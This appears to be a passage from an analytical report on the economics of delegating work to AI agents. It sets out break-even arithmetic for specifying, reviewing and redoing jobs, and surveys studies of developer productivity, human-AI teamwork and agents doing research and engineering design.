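Besides checking an agent's work and redoing its failures, a person has to describe the job first. Delegating therefore saves time when

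time to specify + time to review + chance of failure × time to redo < time to do the job by hand

Suppose a job takes an engineer 120 minutes by hand, or 10 minutes to specify for an agent and 20 to review. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the engineer does the job by hand when it fails, delegating takes the engineer 30 + 120(1 − *p*) minutes on average, which saves time when *p* is above 25%. At the 46% that OpenAI estimates for unaided success on its two-to-four-hour tasks, delegating would take about 95 minutes.

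This assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. If some get through, the time to redo the job has to give way to the average cost of a failure:

share caught × time to redo + share missed × cost of repairing the damage later

If the reviewer catches 80% of failures and each missed one takes up ten hours later, a failure takes up 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 600 = 216 minutes on average. Delegating then saves time only if the agent succeeds on more than 58% of tasks.

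| Failures the reviewer catches | Later cost of a missed failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 25% |
| 80% | 10 hours | 58% |
| 50% | 10 hours | 75% |
| 80% | 40 hours | 84% |

In the second row, each failure the reviewer catches takes up two hours instead of ten, so reviewing saves an average of 384 minutes per failure. Reviewing takes 20 minutes per job, so it saves time overall as long as the agent fails more than about 5% of jobs. If a missed failure takes up 40 hours, that threshold falls to about 1%.

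Very small jobs may not be worth delegating. *CADWorld* (2026) tests agents that operate design software, and compares how long people and agents took on six tasks that both completed. People took 34 to 147 seconds, and the fastest successful agent runs took 83 to 215 seconds. Someone who needs a minute to describe a 34-second change loses time even if the agent never fails.

### What changes when an agent replaces a copilot

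*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared two modes of GitHub Copilot in an experiment with 24 developers. Ask mode answers questions in the code editor, while Agent mode does more of the work itself. The tasks were the kind a newcomer to an existing codebase would face. The average time was 61.7% lower with Agent mode than with Ask mode, and scores on a standard questionnaire about how demanding the work felt were 57.4% lower.

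Correctness didn't improve significantly, but an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction. The developers also moved from working with the tool to passively supervising it, so they may have saved some of the time by doing less to understand or check the code. If they let more errors through, fixing them later could take back part of the time saved.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an older experiment, with a large gain in correctness and little change in total time. In spring 2025, they recruited 20 students, most of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. All used GitHub Copilot every week and none had used an agent. Each had 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with OpenHands, an open-source agent that ran Claude Sonnet 3.7. The tasks were to gather data from the web and analyse it, add a feature to a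 large existing project, or fix a bug in such a project. Participants got 25% of tasks right with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Three of the four authors worked for the company that develops OpenHands.

Participants who succeeded with the agent spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time, compared with 25.1 for those who succeeded with Copilot. The average total, including the time the agent spent working, was 27.9 minutes, so the agent saved time only for people who had something else to do while it ran. These averages exclude everyone who failed, which leaves about five people with Copilot and twelve with the agent. The two groups may also have differed in skill or in how hard their tasks were.

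Chen and colleagues had picked problems that existing agents hadn't solved, so the 60% is some evidence that even people new to agents could get more out of one than it achieved alone. However, they didn't run the agent by itself for comparison.

The participants had more trouble following what the agent did than what Copilot did. One asked why the agent had created ten files of more than a thousand lines each. In the survey afterwards, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, though with so few people this could be chance. Many would still have chosen Copilot for future work. Balepur and colleagues later found a clearer difference when they tested students on code an agent had written for them.

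### From faster coding to more software

The best-known trial of AI and programming speed, which METR ran in early 2025, is now out of date. It found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. METR started a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again deciding at random which tasks allowed AI. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

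METR considers those results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most.

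Later estimates are higher but rely on weaker methods. In METR's May 2026 survey, people estimated a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in their speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged their speed in earlier studies. Researchers at OpenAI said in a survey that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months, which shows how much they value the agents but doesn't measure how much more they produce with them.

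METR has also estimated the pace of progress at a whole company, Anthropic. Its November finding, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. People at Anthropic worked alongside those agents, so we can't tell from the estimate what either would have achieved alone.

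Records of developers' output avoid the problem of self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studied a company where management had ordered a doubling of output. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use hadn't changed in the same months. Its main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, with most of the gain building up as people used the tools more. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, which could be due to chance. Those methods may be too strict, because they attribute much of the company-wide rise in early 2026 to the passage of time rather than to AI.

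Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month, which is small next to a salary. But the share of changes that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that the company reversed didn't rise, but nobody measured what the extra changes were worth to customers.

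A pull request has to pass through more stages before it reaches a customer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at each stage, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted AI with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: code completion, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone until they finish.

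| What they counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits were up by 40% with code completion, 140% when supervised agents were added, and 180% when agents that work alone were added too. The agents that work alone therefore increased the number of commits by about a sixth, much less than adding supervised agents did.

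Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to release. They estimate that more output from one stage is a poor substitute for effort at the next (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If a stage's output grows by a factor *A* and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

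[θA^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is how strongly the next stage's output responds to a small increase in the earlier stage's. With θ at 0.5, chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. On this account, a team that already produces plenty of code has little to gain from a faster coding agent until it also speeds up reviewing and releasing.

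The model fits the pattern, but other factors could contribute to it. Agents may write longer code for the same feature, which would inflate the first row of the table. Developers may also put more into each release, in which case the last row understates the gain. However, the researchers also looked for effects on users and found none. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also don't cover software that companies build for their own use.

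### What people add to an agent

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 published papers on people working with generative AI across many kinds of task. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If scores follow a bell curve, an average result for the combination would beat about 36% of the better partner's results.

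Comparing a combination with the better of the person or the AI alone sets a demanding standard. The better one is picked after the results are in and may have scored higher partly by chance, while a real team has to guess beforehand which will do better. Results also varied widely around the average. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

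In some settings, people working with AI do better than either alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI answered 81.7% of questions correctly. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and picking the best AI for each question in hindsight would have got about three quarters right. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI answers, so most of their advantage over a randomly chosen AI must have come from choosing well between the two. Choosing between two answers takes judgement, but it is much easier than finding a fault in a thousand lines of code.

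Evidence about 2026 agents on long tasks comes mostly from AI research. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, studied how much direction an agent needs to build a benchmark for other AI models. This is a kind of design work, since the agent has to decide what to measure, write the tasks and build the grading. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did the work in ten rounds, and five automatic quality checks rejected broken or impossible tasks. Among benchmarks that passed, lower scores by the tested models meant a harder, more useful test.

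| Direction from people | Claude Opus 5's score on the finished benchmark |
|---|---|
| None; the agent chose its own subject | 98.0 |
| One sentence, on judging authors' replies to reviewers | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources, same subject | 65.9 |
| One sentence, on avoiding research ideas that had already failed | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources, same subject | 84.4 |

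The first row is a poor baseline because it is a single run on a different subject. Comparing one-sentence instructions with detailed ones on the same subject is fairer, and the detailed instructions helped in both cases. But they came with a collection of sources, which may explain part of the improvement. Muse Spark also carried out the quality checks, so it may have missed the kinds of faults it was likely to make.

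A third benchmark gives a cleaner test of human help during the work. Its tasks involve bugs that spoil the training of a model without causing an error message. The researchers let an agent work on building the benchmark for five rounds, then split the run into two copies with the same agent, subject and sources. An expert guided one copy while the other continued alone, and the guided copy produced the harder benchmark. One split run isn't enough to tell how often this would happen. The researchers also expect people's contribution to change as models improve.

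In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent system on ten machine-learning topics, from the idea to a finished paper, with seven levels of human involvement. Human help at a few important decisions, such as choosing the hypothesis and reviewing the experiment's design, led to better papers than either full autonomy or approval of every step. Ten topics is a small sample for ranking seven levels of involvement, but the result agrees with the evidence that agents do better when they get missing details before they start coding.

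Badly timed or badly organised help can make results worse. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, an old model, with a less active user and with one who volunteered information at a fixed point. With the more active user, the model solved 19 coding tasks it had failed with the other, but failed 6 it had solved. On research tasks, it gained 8 and lost 7. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which AI models played the people. Adding collaborators could lower performance, but a shared memory and a named person to approve certain actions improved it, most clearly in teams of three. Real people might coordinate better than the simulated ones, or get tired and do worse.

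### Help in design work

Design studies offer less direct evidence. The closest comparison is Yoshioka's three converters, where agents worked on the same circuit with different amounts of human input. One agent was given an older human design at the start, which saved it many hours. Another got advice during the work but still missed its target. This fits the pattern in AI research, but with only one run of each kind, we can't tell whether the timing of the help or its content made the difference.

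*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a more independent agent. GPT-6 Astra redesigned a stent, the mesh tube that holds an artery open, by changing a computer model and reading simulation results. One run took 35 hours from the first simulation to the last. A conventional optimiser can refine a shape, but a person has to choose the structure first. In this case the agent chose the structure, based on the results for the original design.

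People still set up the problem and deliberately prevented the agent from changing that setup. The agent could change the part only through a program written for that geometry. The experiment compared the agent with automatic optimisers, so it doesn't show what an engineer's advice during those 35 hours would have added. The stent came from an openly published research design, and a state-of-the-art commercial one would leave less room for improvement.

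### How much time the help takes

Many jobs need no help once they have started. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found that in 58% of pull requests from GitHub's agent, nobody sent the agent back to do more. Of these pull requests, developers made no extra changes to 62% of the ones that projects merged, and finished or adjusted the rest themselves. Longer jobs need help more often. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

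Most interventions seem to take much less work than redoing the job. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people who worked with agents to recall the most serious difficulty in each task. Of 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, 76% moved forward because a person stepped in and 23% because the agent recovered by itself. People mostly gave the agent information it lacked. They edited part of the work in 3.2% of cases and took it over in 0.7%. More than half of the agents' main outputs needed substantial revision, but agents made three quarters of those revisions themselves after a person's comments. People may overestimate their own part when they recall such episodes, so the 76% is a rough figure.

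An agent can break even at a lower success rate when its failures are quicker to correct. In the earlier example, the reviewer catches 80% of failures, and each missed one wastes ten hours. Suppose that correcting a caught failure takes half an hour of guidance instead of two hours of redoing the job. The average time lost per failure then falls from 216 minutes to 144, and the success rate the agent needs falls from 58% to 37.5%. Missed failures account for 120 of the 144 minutes. Halving the share that the reviewer misses would save 57 minutes per failure, while an agent that needed no guidance to correct its mistakes would save 24.
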